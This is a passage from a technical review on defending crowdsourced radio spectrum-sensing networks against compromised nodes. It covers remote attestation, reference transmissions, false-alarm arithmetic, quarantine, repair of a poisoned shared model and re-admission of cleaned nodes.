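In remote attestation, a trusted verifier sends the node a fresh random number, called a challenge. A protected part of the node computes a short code, called a hash, from the node's software. The hash changes if the software does. The protected part signs the hash and the challenge with a secret key. The verifier compares the hash with that of the approved version, and the challenge prevents the node from replaying an old answer. All eight falsification attacks in the table ran from a modified sensing program, so attesting that program should catch them all, including freeze.

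Checking that a node runs genuine software would not have caught the KiwiSDR backdoor, because the hidden login was part of that software. *MADEA* (Prapty, Trimananda and colleagues, 2025) also excludes physical attacks, in which someone reprograms the device through a cable or tampers with its parts. Its prototype relies on the operating system to measure itself, so an attacker who takes over the operating system could falsify the result. Dedicated hardware is safer, but many cheap devices lack it.

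Energy use is a poor reason not to attest a node like a Raspberry Pi. Prapty and colleagues argue that frequent attestation uses too much energy, and estimate that checking a 1.84-watt camera every minute would take about 26 watt-hours a year. That is less than 0.2% of the camera's annual consumption, and the estimate seems about 60 times too high. At 1.84 watts and their assumed 1.6 milliseconds per check, the total is about 0.43 watt-hours. On a tiny battery-powered controller, however, attestation could interrupt a measurement, because checking just 4 kilobytes of memory took 450 milliseconds.

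Reference transmissions test the whole chain from antenna to report. *When Crowdsourcing Meets Mobile Sensing* (2015) proposes them for calibrating how strongly each contributor receives a signal. They can also reveal compromised nodes. Suppose an honest node is wrong in 10% of tests and a compromised one also flips a quarter of its reports, which raises its error rate to 30%. If the operator flags any node with at least six errors in 20 tests, it catches 58% of such compromised nodes and wrongly flags about 1% of honest ones. A node that falsifies only reports about its owner's transmitter will perform like an honest node unless the test signal resembles that transmitter's.

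Some reference signals already exist. Cheap receivers can use signals from mobile-phone masts to correct their frequency errors, and *LocaRDS* (2020) builds a reference dataset from the positions that aircraft broadcast twice a second. The arrival-time checks described earlier use these broadcasts, and *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories* ran the checks on eight months of OpenSky data faster than real time. However, public signals are less effective than secret ones for detecting fake nodes, because a fake node can copy a real receiver's reports.

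The same approach works outside radio. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (2025) describes AirCasting, a project in which volunteers measure air quality with portable sensors. They calibrate their devices against reference standards and compare readings taken at the same place, which catches both drifting sensors and false data.

Limiting enrolment slows an attacker down. If the operator of a network with 100 honest nodes admits only five new ones a month, an attacker needs at least five months to enrol 25 fakes, which would then make up a fifth of the network. The operator also has to stop one device from posing as several. *Single-board Device Individual Authentication based on Hardware Performance and Autoencoder Transformer Models* (2023) tries to recognise individual boards by small differences in how their hardware performs, using 45 Raspberry Pis in the Electrosense network.

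### What an alert is worth

Suppose four of an operator's 200 nodes are compromised, and a check flags 95% of compromised nodes and 2% of honest ones. On average, it flags 3.8 compromised nodes (4 × 0.95) and 3.9 honest ones (196 × 0.02), so an alert is about as likely to be false as true. If the compromised nodes use an attack that the check catches only 4% of the time, such as freeze, it produces an average of 0.16 true alerts and the same 3.9 false ones.

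These figures are for one check per node. A detector that runs every 50 seconds checks each node 1,728 times a day, so a 2% false-alarm rate would produce nearly 6,800 false alarms a day across the network. The operator could instead wait to act until a node looks unusual in at least five of ten successive checks. If false alarms were independent, this rule would produce only about one every 40 days across the network and would still catch almost every node running a detectable attack within about eight minutes. But false alarms often have a lasting cause. For example, a Raspberry Pi 3 will look unusual in all ten checks if the operator judges it by a model of Raspberry Pi 4s.

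Adding a second check of a different kind helps more. If it is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first check's errors, the two together flag 3.6 compromised nodes and only 0.08 honest ones. Prapty and colleagues combine checks this way. A router compares each packet with a list of the device's normal traffic, and an unfamiliar packet triggers attestation. In their tests, the traffic monitor caught every malware sample and wrongly flagged about 1% of normal packets.

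### Quarantine and lost coverage

A node in quarantine keeps running and reporting, but the fusion centre gives its reports no weight until someone has investigated. Quarantine is easy to reverse, and the reports that arrive in the meantime may help show whether the node is compromised. In a learning network, the operator should also stop sending the node new versions of the shared model, since an attacker could use them to design evasion signals. Prapty and colleagues say that even quarantine may be an overreaction when the only evidence is suspicious traffic.

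Honest nodes in unusual places are the most at risk of wrongful removal, and robust aggregation rules also tend to ignore them. *Reputation Aware Collaborative Spectrum Sensing* finds that earlier reputation systems perform poorly when a licence holder's signal reaches only part of the network. The paper's method builds a map of where signals should be present, and in simulations it detected up to 95% of malicious nodes.

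*Secure Collaborative Sensing for Crowdsourcing Spectrum Data in White Space Networks* takes a similar approach with a grid of square cells. It looks for outliers within each cell, then compares neighbouring cells to find those that may contain many malicious nodes, allowing for natural uncertainty in the readings. Neither a map nor a grid can confirm the readings of a node that is alone in its valley. If that node disagrees with the others, the operator has good reason to run attestation or send someone with a portable receiver, but the disagreement is weak grounds for expelling it.

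How much suspicion an operator can tolerate in a node depends on what is at stake. Bhattacharjee, Debroy and Chatterjee offer two ways to score a node's trustworthiness from unusual reports, an optimistic one for systems with an ordinary attitude to risk and a conservative one for cautious systems. An operator could sensibly use both, quarantining a node based on its optimistic score and trusting it again based on its conservative score.

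Removing any node reduces coverage. If three nodes are in range of a transmitter and each independently detects it with probability 0.8, at least one detects it 99.2% of the time. With two nodes this falls to 96%, and with one to 80%. Removing the wrong node can also help the attacker. If two of five nodes are compromised, the honest nodes have a majority, but if the operator removes an honest node by mistake, half of the remaining four are compromised. An attacker might provoke this mistake by transmitting a weak signal that only one honest node can receive.

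### Repairing the shared model

Expelling a compromised node does not remove its effect on the model. Subtracting its past updates can increase the error, because honest nodes have since adjusted the model in response to them. Suppose the correct value of a parameter is 0, a compromised node raises it to 1, and honest training then removes 10% of the remaining error in each round. After ten rounds the value is about 0.35. Subtracting the original 1 gives −0.65, which is further from the correct value than before.

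An operator can repair the model more cleanly by returning to a version saved before the compromise and training again from there without the node. Saved models need little storage. The spectrum-sensing model with 16,000 parameters takes up about 64 kilobytes, so saving it for 100 rounds takes about 6.4 megabytes. This method also works with secure aggregation, because the server can still see the shared model.

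The operator has to know when the compromise began, but the first alert gives only the latest possible date. A node that used a poorly detected attack may have been sending false updates for months. If the date is uncertain, retraining from the beginning is safer. This is practical for a small model, since transferring 64 kilobytes each way for 100 rounds adds up to about 13 megabytes per node. Battery-powered nodes might not be able to retrain a model with millions of parameters.

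Some traces of the removed node remain outside the model. In the SDR experiment by Weerasinghe and colleagues, the other nodes held copies of the compromised node's support vectors, which the operator would have to delete before retraining. The operator also needs to check any labels that came from the node or from a poisoned version of the model. Waiting for training by honest nodes to erase a backdoor is risky, because the operator cannot confirm that the backdoor is gone without knowing its trigger.

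In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies malicious updates in federated learning as model poisoning. The taxonomy does not include procedures for quarantine and repair, so operators have to write their own.

### Letting a node back in

Restarting a node removes malware that exists only in memory, but the attacker can return through the same flaw. Before re-admitting a node, the operator should therefore:

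1. fix the flaw, or at least change the password or setting that let the attacker in
2. reinstall the software from a trusted copy and issue new keys, since the attacker may have copied the old ones
3. confirm the installation by attestation
4. record a new behavioural fingerprint, for which Huertas Celdrán and colleagues recommend about ten days
5. include the node in reference tests during that time, without counting its reports.

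The fourth step can go wrong if the attacker is still present, because the detector would then learn the attacker's behaviour as normal. Comparing the new fingerprint with those of similar nodes reduces this risk.

These steps don't help if a volunteer falsified the reports deliberately. The operator can only exclude that person, who may return with a new account. Recognising the old board by its hardware would force them to buy another, but a Raspberry Pi is cheap. In an open network, a waiting period before any new node's reports count is probably a stronger deterrent, although it also delays honest newcomers.
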